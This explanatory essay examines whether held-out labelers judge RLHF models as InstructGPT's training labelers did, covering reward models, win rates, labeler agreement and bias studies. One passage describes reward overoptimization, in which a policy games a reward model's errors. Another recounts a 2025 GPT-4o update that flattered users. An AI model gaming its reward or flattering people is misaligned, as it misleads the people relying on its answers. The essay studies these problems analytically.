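# Do held-out labelers agree with training labelers about RLHF models?

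## Why a model's trainers should not be its only graders

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for goals they cannot write down as a rule but can recognize in an example, such as a clear summary or a tactful reply. The judgments come mostly from paid labelers, and the same labelers usually grade the finished model. This is a weakness because a model that has learned the tastes of forty particular people should do well when they grade it, whether or not anyone else would like its answers.

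In 2022 OpenAI checked its InstructGPT models for this problem. It hired a second group of labelers, called held-out labelers, who had supplied none of the training data. It then asked both them and the training labelers, whose work had shaped the models, to judge the models.

### From labelers' choices to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks RLHF into three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues followed these steps with about 40 labelers to turn GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

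The labelers first wrote demonstrations of how the model ought to answer about 13,000 prompts, often ones that customers had sent to OpenAI. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, producing a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

Labelers next compared model outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, includes a small example. A 20-year-old asks for tips because he is going to the beach the next day on the first real date of his life. One model's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and what to do. Another model's summary says that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous, and it ends with "Thanks!" A labeler reads the post and picks the better summary. Labelers can reasonably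 disagree, because the second summary includes more facts but someone who dislikes pleasantries might still choose the first.

From many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt x a numerical score r. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

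Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices as well as possible. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The formula has no term for who is choosing, so when two labelers disagree about "Thanks!", both their choices are used to fit the same score. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that this amounts to assuming a single user with everyone's average preferences.

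In the last step, reinforcement learning, the SFT model becomes the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, so the quantity to maximize is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π_SFT(y|x) is the SFT model's probability for the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. No labeler takes part in this step. Whatever the reward model has learned about the labelers, quirks included, now drives the training.

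By 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer training process, and developers train models in mathematics and code largely on answers that a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Labelers' tastes are also most likely to differ on these matters.

Developers use comparisons again to grade the trained model. Its win rate is the share of comparisons in which labelers prefer its output to a fixed baseline's, so 50% means parity. Stiennon and colleagues used the Reddit posters' own summaries as the baseline. Labelers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with their largest SFT model, which they chose because its quality fell near the middle of the range.

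In a careful comparison, the labeler also sees the two answers in random order and does not know which model wrote which. This blinding removes favoritism toward a model's name and any advantage from being listed first, but it cannot remove the labeler's own taste. If a labeler rewarded friendly sign-offs during training, the model learned to write them, and the same labeler will still prefer answers that have them in a blinded comparison.

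### What a developer can hold out

The standard guard against flattering results in machine learning is to test on data that played no part in training. In RLHF, a developer can hold out prompts. Holding out the users who wrote the prompts is stricter, since one customer's questions tend to resemble each other. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user ID, so every customer prompt in the test set came from someone absent from the training set. A developer can also hold out labelers, so that the people grading the model produced none of its training data.

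Holding out prompts and users does nothing about labelers. The questions are new, but the people who judge the answers bring the same habits that the reward model has already learned. Barreto and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, draw the distinction formally. They separate predicting the choices of known labelers on new material ("intra-user generalisation") from predicting the choices of anyone in the population ("inter-user generalisation"), and they bound how far a preference model's error on its training data can lie from its error across the whole population. Suppose m labelers give n judgments each. For large m the bound is roughly proportional to the square root of

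W/(mn) + B/m,

where W is how much the error varies within one labeler's judgments, on average, and B is how much the average error varies between labelers. More judgments from the same people shrink W/(mn) toward zero and leave B/m where it was. Only more labelers reduce it. For a fixed budget of judgments the bound is lowest when every judgment comes from a freshly drawn person, which is close to the opposite of hiring a small team and keeping it busy.

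The derivation assumes that the labelers are a random sample of the people the model is meant to serve. Paid labelers are hardly a random sample, and if they all come from one unusual group, adding more labelers from that group will not help.

### Three failures that go by the name of overfitting

People often say an RLHF model has "overfit" when it pleases its graders more than it should. The word covers at least three different failures.

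One is that the model learns preferences specific to certain labelers. Suppose two of the busiest labelers on a team like friendly sign-offs and hardly anyone else does. The reward model gives sign-offs a high score, and the policy starts ending its summaries with "Thanks!" This is the closest of the three to textbook overfitting, though here the model has fit too closely to a sample of people.

In overoptimization, by contrast, the policy exploits errors in the reward model that correspond to no labeler's taste, for instance by repeating rare words that happen to raise the score. In the lecture slides *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where training and test accuracy measure the same task on different data, because the score in overoptimization was never quite the right measure. The slides describe an experiment by Gao, Schulman and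 Hilton (2023) that shows the effect. They let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they trained a policy against a small model, the small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

The remaining failure is learning a shared bias, meaning a way in which nearly all the judges depart from the intended standard. If labelers in a hurry don't check a summary against the post, new labelers will miss a fluent mistake as easily as the old ones. Lambert's slides describe what looks like an example. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Testers who compared it with the older version preferred it, and only some expert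 testers said that it felt off.

The failures leave different traces, at least in their pure forms:

| Failure | Reward model's score | Win rate with training labelers | Win rate with held-out labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler-specific preferences | High | High | Lower |
| Overoptimization | High | Low | Low |
| Shared bias | High | High | High |

A check with held-out labelers tests for labeler-specific preferences, the only case in which the two groups disagree. Training labelers can detect overoptimization themselves, since they will also dislike the outputs. If the two groups share a bias, both will rate the model highly even though it is worse than it appears.

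### Where the worry came from

OpenAI's researchers recognized this problem in their first work on RLHF for language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. The company Scale AI supplied the labelers, and the researchers sent comparisons back to Scale, in random order, for the final evaluation. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same set of people who had trained it. A good result, they reasoned, shows that the reward model and the policy fit the labelers' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the researchers care about, and the training favors any output that exploits peculiarities of the labeling process. As a modest remedy, they printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

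That warning raises two concerns, and testing with new labelers addresses only the first. If a model has learned the quirks of individual labelers, its win rate should be lower with other people. If labelers reward something other than what researchers want, the win rate may not drop, because new labelers can do the same. Ziegler and colleagues' agreement figures may reflect this second problem. When people picked the best of four Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25% agreement, two of the authors chose the same summary 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and an author and a labeler only 38%. The margins of error are too wide for a firm conclusion, but this pattern is what one would expect if the labelers shared a standard that differed from the authors', and the trained models did win the labelers' approval by copying whole sentences from the source.

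Labelers' agreement with researchers varied a good deal across later projects. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and reported that the labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, where guessing would give 50%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% for choices between two responses at Anthropic, which had not selected its labelers for agreement.

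*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) provided evidence from a neighboring field that a model can learn who its labelers are. It appeared in the same year as Ziegler and colleagues' warning and studied three datasets for testing language understanding. In MNLI, a labeler reads one sentence and writes another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, labelers write multiple-choice questions. A few people wrote most of the questions in these last two datasets, and one labeler wrote 24% of OpenBookQA's. The paper reports three experiments with BERT, a strong language model at the time.

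They first added the labeler's ID to each example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, which suggests that knowing who wrote a question helps the model answer it, although the gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance. They then removed the IDs and trained the model to identify the author from the text alone, choosing among each dataset's five most productive labelers and "other". Its F1 scores for those five labelers (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 on MNLI.

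The last experiment is the closest to a held-out-labeler check. In each dataset, Geva and colleagues chose five groups of five minor labelers. For each group, they trained a model on everyone else's examples, then compared its accuracy on all the group's examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Examples | Labelers | Accuracy without and with labeler IDs | Change in accuracy on unseen labelers, in points |
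|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% and 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% and 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% and 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell for every group, by as much as 23 points. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, and those on CommonsenseQA varied widely from run to run.

A drop in accuracy could also mean that the unseen labelers wrote harder questions. To check, the researchers held out the examples of each of the five most productive labelers in turn, then moved 10 to 30% of them into the training set. If the questions were just harder, this should have helped little. But on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had not learned how those labelers write. On MNLI almost nothing changed, which suggests that difficulty explains most of the variation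 there. Geva and colleagues think labelers' habits may matter less on MNLI because it is larger and spreads the work more evenly across labelers. They recommend that different people write the training and test sets.

It is uncertain how far this applies to RLHF, because those labelers wrote text, while RLHF labelers mostly compare it. Written text reveals more of a person's habits than a choice between two summaries, which provides only one bit of information. Comparisons also filter out some personal habits. Raj (2026) found in *PEBS* that people who score answers from 0 to 100 differ in their baseline and in how much of the scale they use, so a reward model trained on their pooled scores fits an average that matches no actual person. Correcting for each person's habits cut the error in predicted scores by 8.6% but did not change the accuracy on pairs, since a strict grader and a lenient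 one can still rank two answers the same way.

A reward model can learn an individual rater's taste from that rater's scores. *TIGER* (2026) reports on five reward models, each trained on one rater's scores of research ideas. Some of the raters were language models. For every rater, the model trained on that rater's own scores was the most accurate at predicting which of two ideas the rater had scored higher. In one comparison between two language-model raters, the margin was 9 percentage points. Because each model had only one rater, the result doesn't show how much of an individual's taste remains when a developer pools ratings from dozens of people.

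InstructGPT's labelers could have influenced the model in two ways, because they wrote the demonstrations and also ranked the outputs. There were about 40 of them, fewer than half as many as worked on OpenBookQA. The earlier experiments could not show how much of the model's win rate depended on those 40 people, so OpenAI had to have other people judge the outputs.

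## How InstructGPT was judged by held-out labelers

Ouyang and colleagues found both the training labelers and the held-out labelers through Scale AI and Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The held-out labelers did not take the screening test that OpenAI had used to choose the training labelers.

### How OpenAI chose its labelers

OpenAI's earlier RLHF projects had mostly asked labelers to judge summaries. InstructGPT's customers asked for a much wider range of things, and some of their prompts touched on controversial or sensitive topics. OpenAI therefore wanted labelers who could spot harmful answers and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. It tested candidates in four ways:

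- Candidates flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent, sexual or political ones. Researchers had labeled the same material and measured how often the candidates agreed with them.
- Candidates ranked several models' answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
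- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. For legal reasons OpenAI could not hire by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team that could cover many areas between them.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The last test was subjective, so they made the final choice by judgment, working from anonymized results.

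In three of the four tests, candidates did well if they judged or wrote as the researchers would have liked. OpenAI therefore chose its training labelers partly for sharing its researchers' taste, and InstructGPT could have ended up suited to people with that taste. The held-out check is harder to pass because the new labelers were not selected for that taste. But the two groups then differed both in screening and in whether they had produced training data. If the held-out labelers had liked InstructGPT less, OpenAI could not have told whether the model had learned the training labelers' quirks or whether unscreened people judge differently. Similar results in both groups make this less of a worry, unless the two effects cancelled out.

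OpenAI also worked closely with the training labelers, and kept the team small partly to make this possible. It ran an onboarding process, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

| | Training labelers | Held-out labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 40 | Not reported |
| Recruited through | Upwork and Scale AI | The same vendors |
| Took the screening test | Yes | No |
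| Supplied training data | Yes | No |
| Onboarding and chat with researchers | Yes | Not reported |
| Agreement within the group | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 77.3 ± 1.3% |

### What the labelers compared

The evaluation covered GPT-3 and the models that OpenAI had built from it, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 was tested both on its own and with a "few-shot" prefix, which is text added to get the model to follow instructions. The models built from it were SFT models and two kinds of RLHF model. For one kind, OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning to keep the model from doing worse on standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues usually use "InstructGPT" to mean this kind.

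All the labelers used the same interface. For each prompt, they rated every answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. The researchers used these rankings to calculate each model's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

They did this for two sets of prompts. Customers had written the first set for earlier InstructGPT models, mostly as plain instructions. Such prompts could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers added a second set that customers had written for GPT-3. These prompts often start a text for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that begins with Alfred and Theo.

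Ouyang and colleagues report the held-out win rates only in a chart, without printed values. The chart has four panels, one for each combination of labeler group and prompt set. An appendix chart divides the 1-to-7 ratings in the same way, also without printed values, and they report that the ratings largely follow the win rates. They write that held-out labelers ranked the models much as the training labelers did, and that every InstructGPT model still did far better than the GPT-3 baselines. Taken literally, this means that even the smallest InstructGPT model did far better than the largest GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

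Two better-known numbers come from the paper's main evaluation, in which training labelers compared the models' outputs directly. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and to few-shot GPT-3 71 ± 4% of the time. InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4 ± 2% against the SFT baseline is the printed number closest to what the chart plots, but the researchers do not present it as a held-out result either.

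A held-out win rate reveals less when the opponent is weak, and GPT-3 is easy to beat. In an example the researchers picked out, both models were given a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story prompts, while InstructGPT started telling the story. Almost anyone would prefer InstructGPT's answer, so held-out and training labelers could agree on many such pairs even if InstructGPT had picked up some of the training labelers' habits.

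The SFT model is a closer match to InstructGPT because it also follows instructions, but it learned from the same labelers' demonstrations. Suppose those labelers often began their answers with a courteous phrase, and both models copied it. A held-out labeler who disliked the phrase would rate both models lower, so InstructGPT's win rate against the SFT model would hardly change. The dislike would instead appear on the chart as a higher win rate for GPT-3 against the SFT model. InstructGPT's win rate therefore mainly tests what the model learned after the demonstrations. Detecting habits that came from the demonstrations would also require comparing GPT-3's win rates between the two groups of labelers.

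OpenAI trained versions with different learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each training step, and kept those with the highest human ratings on a 1-to-7 scale. The training labelers probably gave these ratings. If so, OpenAI both trained and selected the final models to suit those labelers. The held-out comparison also tests for the effect of this selection, provided the held-out labelers took no part in it.

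### The instructions changed between training and evaluation

OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because Ouyang and colleagues say these were what the researchers really cared about. Training the model on the same priorities would have required teaching it when to refuse a request. The researchers left that for later work, since the right level of caution depends on the application and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests.

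As an exception to the new order, labelers had to choose the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes area such as medicine, law or loan applications. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

For a harmful request, a labeler who followed the training instructions would have ranked a full answer first, and the reward model would have learned to score such answers highly. Under the evaluation instructions, the same labeler should usually rank a more careful answer above the full one. The training labelers were therefore judging by a different standard from the one they had taught the model, and InstructGPT's win rate with them may have been lower than under the old instructions.

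This matters because the held-out labelers' win rate is compared with the training labelers' win rate. If the change of instructions lowered the training labelers' win rate, it could have hidden part of the advantage that a model gets from being graded by its own trainers. Alternatively, training labelers who were used to putting helpfulness first may have continued to do so, which would have made them favor InstructGPT more than the held-out labelers did.

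Detailed instructions can also make two groups' preferences look more alike than they are. For example, OpenAI told labelers that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise and should not call the matter unclear. Any two labelers who follow this rule will make the same choice, whatever they would have preferred without it.

We can't easily tell how many comparisons the change affected. Labelers marked 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as sensitive, but there is no such figure for the test set. Truthfulness matters on more prompts than that. For instance, 11.8% of the test prompts called for an answer that used only information in the prompt. On tasks of this kind, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time, so the new emphasis on truthfulness probably helped InstructGPT against GPT-3 with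 both groups. InstructGPT's success is also somewhat more impressive because labelers judged it by a standard that OpenAI had not trained it to meet.

All of this assumes that the held-out labelers used the same evaluation instructions as the training labelers. That is the natural reading of the paper, but Ouyang and colleagues do not confirm it.

### Why the unscreened labelers agreed more often

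Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider both rates quite high for such a complex task, and compare them with the 73 ± 4% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found among researchers who judged summaries.

The difference between the groups is smaller than it may look. If a share p of labelers prefers the more popular of two answers, two labelers picked at random will agree with probability

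p² + (1 − p)².

If the share of labelers who chose the more popular answer were the same for every comparison, 72.6% agreement among training labelers would mean that share was about 84%. For held-out labelers, 77.3% agreement would mean it was about 87%.

Neither rate measures agreement between the two groups. If every training labeler always chose the longer answer and every held-out labeler always chose the shorter one, agreement would be 100% within each group and zero between them. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how often a training labeler and a held-out labeler made the same choice, which would have tested more directly whether the groups shared preferences.

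The InstructGPT paper does not explain why the held-out labelers, who were not screened, agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did, so the possible reasons that follow are conjecture. One is that the held-out labelers had easier comparisons, in which one answer was more often clearly better. Most of OpenAI's training comparisons involved outputs from SFT models, which were probably similar in quality, whereas the final evaluation also included GPT-3's much weaker answers. Only the training labelers had worked on the training comparisons, so if their agreement rate includes those, the difference in difficulty alone could account for the gap.

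Timing may also have mattered. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project and rewrote parts that labelers found confusing. The held-out labelers may have worked only from the final version, while the training labelers' rate may include choices they made under earlier versions.

The screening could even have lowered agreement. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognize speech offensive to many different groups, and people with different sensitivities may disagree more about a sensitive answer. The 75% cutoff also didn't guarantee that labelers would agree with each other. If two labelers each match the researchers on 75% of comparisons, and their disagreements with the researchers are independent, they will match each other on only 62.5%.

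The held-out labelers may instead have relied more on obvious cues, such as length. People who use the same shortcut will agree often, so the unscreened group's 77.3% agreement rate does not show that it had better judgment. It would help to know how often these labelers agreed with OpenAI's researchers, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report this.

### How OpenAI described the result

OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models on 27 January 2022, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, and concluded that the models "haven't solely overfit" to the training labelers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues released their paper on 4 March and concluded that the models "aren't simply overfitting" to those preferences.

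The first wording is weaker because it rules out only that overfitting explains everything. "Simply" can mean the same thing, but a reader could easily take the second wording to deny any overfitting. The conclusions also rest on different evidence. OpenAI based the announcement's conclusion on two experiments, the held-out comparison and a test of whether reward models could predict the choices of labelers they had not learned from. In the paper, the conclusion follows directly from the held-out comparison, and the test of reward models comes afterward as further support.

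The weaker wording is safer because Ouyang and colleagues describe the result in two ways. In their introduction, held-out labelers prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3 "at about the same rate" as training labelers do. In the results section, they write that InstructGPT still greatly outperformed GPT-3, which could be true even if its win rate had fallen. If held-out labelers had preferred InstructGPT 75% of the time instead of 85%, for example, it would still have won easily. Overfitting could then have explained the ten-point drop, but not all of InstructGPT's success.

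The researchers call the comparison a "preliminary" experiment and ask for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do. They do not claim that their labelers were the right people for a model to learn from. They say InstructGPT reflects the preferences of the training labelers, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees.

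Some of Ouyang and colleagues' other caveats apply to both groups of labelers. Neither group had written the prompts, so labelers had to guess what the customer wanted, and they could not see where the answer would be used. Ouyang and colleagues also question whether a model should follow the average labeler. They suggest that if a text mainly affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to labelers from that group. An overall win rate doesn't measure how well a model handles such cases, even when two sets of labelers produce the same rate.

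### What OpenAI did not report

Later in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues published a shorter version of the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They reported the same held-out result and agreement rates, and still called the experiment preliminary. They cut the caption of the four-panel chart to one line and moved the test of reward models to the supplement. Neither the conference paper nor its supplement includes the details missing from the original.

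The most important missing detail is the number of held-out labelers. Ouyang and colleagues also do not report how many comparisons each of them made, or how many of the 3,196 test prompts they saw. The acknowledgements list 39 labelers by name without indicating which group each belonged to. Without these numbers, a reader cannot rule out that two or three people made most of the held-out judgments.

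The held-out labelers' exact instructions are also uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues print a long excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations and link to the full document, but they do not say whether both the training and held-out labelers received it. If the held-out labelers had different guidance, or less help from the researchers, the comparison would reflect that difference as well as the effect of holding them out.

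The InstructGPT paper reports no statistical test of the difference between training and held-out labelers. Its claim that both groups preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate is based on similar win rates in the plots. The size of the difference the experiment could have missed depends partly on the number of labelers and comparisons.

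## Testing reward models on labelers they were not trained on

OpenAI's second check used comparisons that the training labelers had already made. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of these labelers' choices and measured how well the models predicted the other labelers' choices. They reported these results as numbers, which they did not do for the held-out win rates.

### The five-fold test

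The researchers split the labelers into five groups that had each supplied roughly the same amount of data. With about 40 labelers, a group would have had around eight people, or fewer if some were especially busy. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups and tested it on the fifth, then trained a new one with a different group left out, until each group had been held out once. They repeated this with three random seeds, which control arbitrary details of training such as the order of the examples.

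The models had 6 billion parameters and the same training settings as the reward model behind InstructGPT. Training adjusts a model's scores to make this loss as small as possible:

loss(θ) = −(1/N) · E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))].

Here r_θ is the score from a reward model with parameters θ, y_w is the answer to prompt x that the labeler preferred, and y_l is the one the labeler ranked lower. E is an average over the dataset. N = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs in one ranking of K answers. Dividing by N keeps a prompt with 36 pairs from counting more than a prompt with 6. Before that division, the loss for a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point higher, 0.69 if it scores both the same, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer one point lower.

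Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the labeler ranked higher, regardless of how far apart the scores are. Random guessing gives 50%. OpenAI dropped ties when it trained its reward models, and presumably dropped them in this test too.

OpenAI had already found a different kind of overfitting in these models. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a reward model overfit after a single pass. Each answer appears in up to K − 1 pairs, so the model saw some answers eight times. The researchers fixed this by processing all of a prompt's pairs together and going through the data only once. This keeps a model from memorizing particular answers, but it can still learn particular labelers' preferences, which the five groups test for.

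The reward models predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of the choices made by labelers in the groups they had trained on, and 69.6 ± 0.9% of those made by labelers in the held-out group. Ouyang and colleagues describe both figures as validation accuracies, so the higher one probably comes from comparisons the models had not seen, made by labelers whose other choices they had trained on. The difference of 2.8 points is probably not due to chance, since the two ranges do not overlap, but it is fairly small. The models beat guessing by 22.4 points with familiar labelers and by 19.6 points with new ones, so they kept seven-eighths of their advantage.

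The paper's appendix swaps the labels on these figures. It gives the "inter- and intra-group" accuracies as 72.4% and 69.6% respectively, which would mean that the reward models predicted the preferences of held-out labelers better than those of the labelers they were trained on. The main text assigns the lower figure to the held-out group and calls the difference a small decrease, which is also the more plausible result. The supplement to the NeurIPS version has the same swapped labels.

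### The best accuracy a reward model could reach

No reward model could have reached 100% accuracy, so 69.6% is closer to the maximum than it may sound. Labelers disagree with each other, and a reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who is choosing. If 70% of labelers prefer answer A, the model can be right at most 70% of the time, by scoring A higher.

More generally, if a share p of labelers prefers A, the best possible predictor is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², as before, and for InstructGPT's training labelers this averaged 72.6%. The ceiling on accuracy then depends on how their disagreements were spread across the pairs:

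| How labelers' preferences divide | Average agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 45.2% of pairs, evenly split on the others | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| 95 to 5 on half the pairs, 65 to 35 on the other half | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| 83.6 to 16.4 on every pair | 72.6% | 83.6% |

The ceiling can't be lower than 72.6%. On any single pair the best predictor is right at least as often as two labelers agree, and the two rates are equal only when labelers are unanimous or evenly split. It can't be higher than about 83.6% either. If labelers agree on a pair with probability a, the best predictor is right with probability

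(1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

This curve flattens as *a* rises, so average accuracy is lower when pairs vary in how contested they are than when all pairs are equally contested.

Some pairs are surely easier than others, so the true ceiling is probably somewhere between the two extremes. If it was 80%, the reward models would have fallen 7.6 points short of it with the labelers they were trained on, and a further 2.8 points short with new labelers. Most of their avoidable errors would then not have come from the labelers being new.

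One labeler's choice matches another's 72.6% of the time, so that is a useful benchmark for the reward models. They predicted a labeler's choice about that accurately when they had been trained on data from the labeler's group, and three points less accurately when they had not.

This analysis assumes that the agreement rate and the accuracies come from comparable pairs, but Ouyang and colleagues do not say which comparisons they used to measure agreement. If these included GPT-3's weak answers, they were easier than the pairs in the five-fold test, and the real ceiling was lower. If they counted a tie declared by only one labeler as a disagreement, labelers agreed more often on the pairs without ties, and the ceiling was higher. The margin of error on the agreement rate matters less, putting the lowest possible ceiling between 71.1% and 74.1% and the highest between 82.5% and 84.7%.

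The calculation also assumes that labelers choose independently and that the held-out group's preferences split the same way as the whole team's. The 77.3% agreement rate from OpenAI's other check does not apply here, because those labelers were not in the five-fold test.

Labelers can disagree because they are inconsistent as well as because their tastes differ. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on why labelers disagree, cites a finding that labelers responded inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The formulas above still hold in that case, because p can include slips as well as preferences, but inconsistency changes how to interpret the gap between groups. Suppose InstructGPT labelers who saw the same pair twice would have changed their minds 25% of the time. They would then have agreed with themselves on 75% of pairs, hardly more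 often than they agreed with each other. A reward model would have had few individual tastes to pick up, so a small gap would be unsurprising. But Xu and Jurgens also describe evidence that individual labelers have stable biases, so inconsistency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Familiar colleagues and ordinary answers

Because all the labelers in the five-fold test had passed the same screening and belonged to the same team, the test does not mix the effect of holding labelers out with the effect of screening, as the win-rate check does. Each labeler was held out in turn, so the result does not depend on who was in one small group.

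The drawback is that the held-out labelers had worked from the same instructions as the training labelers and could ask the researchers questions in the same chat room. Ouyang and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly in their appendix, saying that the reward models generalize to held-out labelers "drawn from the same set as the training labelers". They do not report testing how well a reward model predicted the rankings of the separately hired labelers, which would have combined the two checks.

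The 2.8-point gap may also reflect factors other than labelers' preferences. If labelers worked on different kinds of prompts, or joined at different stages of the project, the held-out group's comparisons could have been harder. But if several labelers ranked answers to the same prompt, the reward model could have learned from some of the held-out group's prompts during training, which would have made the gap look smaller. The paper does not give enough detail to tell whether either happened.

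A more serious limit is that the five-fold test measures accuracy only on ordinary answers. Most came from SFT models, and no policy had yet been trained against these particular reward models, so none had learned to exploit their errors.

Suppose a reward model has learned from two labelers to favor answers that end with "Thanks!", the friendly sign-off from earlier, and that this changes its choice on 2% of pairs. With labelers who do not care about sign-offs, the habit can lower its accuracy by at most two points. But a policy trained on that reward model can add "Thanks!" to every answer. A small loss of accuracy on new labelers can therefore become a large change in the policy's behavior. It can also have no effect on the policy, if the errors concern features the policy cannot easily produce or if the penalty for drifting from the SFT model prevents the change. Only testing the finished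 policy can distinguish these cases, which is a reason to have both of OpenAI's checks.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a different reward model from those in the five-fold test, one that learned from all five groups of labelers. The test result is therefore evidence about OpenAI's method of training reward models, and only indirectly about the final one.

### Why the choice of groups matters

How a researcher divides the labelers affects what the test can find. Ouyang and colleagues balanced their groups by amount of data and mention no other criterion. Suppose they otherwise assigned the 40 labelers at random to groups of eight, and two of the labelers liked friendly sign-offs. The chance that both were in the same group is 7 in 39, or about 18%. If they were not, then whenever one was held out, the other was helping to train the reward model. If ten labelers shared a taste, some of them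 would always have been in the training groups, and the held-out group in any one round would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one of them too. Random groups are therefore best at revealing habits that belong to a single person.

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, compared random groups of labelers with groups based on labelers' habits. They had 73 labelers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. They recorded how long each question took and what the labelers typed, and used this to calculate how much each labeler relied on shortcuts, such as writing the correct option first or copying words from the passage. As a check, they also gave labelers puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and the scores correlated moderately with the shortcut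 measures.

For each shortcut, the researchers trained a model on questions from the third of labelers who used it most and tested the model on everyone else's questions. They compared this with training on a random set of labelers, and with a random set of questions that ignored who wrote them. The amount of training data was the same in all three cases. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Shortcut | Heaviest users | Random labelers | Random questions |
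|---|---|---|---|
| Spending little time | 84.3 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| Making little effort | 85.1 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Putting the correct option first | 87.3 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Using the passage's first or last sentence | 84.8 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| Repeating words across questions | 86.9 | 86.6 | 87.5 |
| Copying from the passage | 83.8 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| Combined measure | 83.4 | 86.9 | 87.5 |

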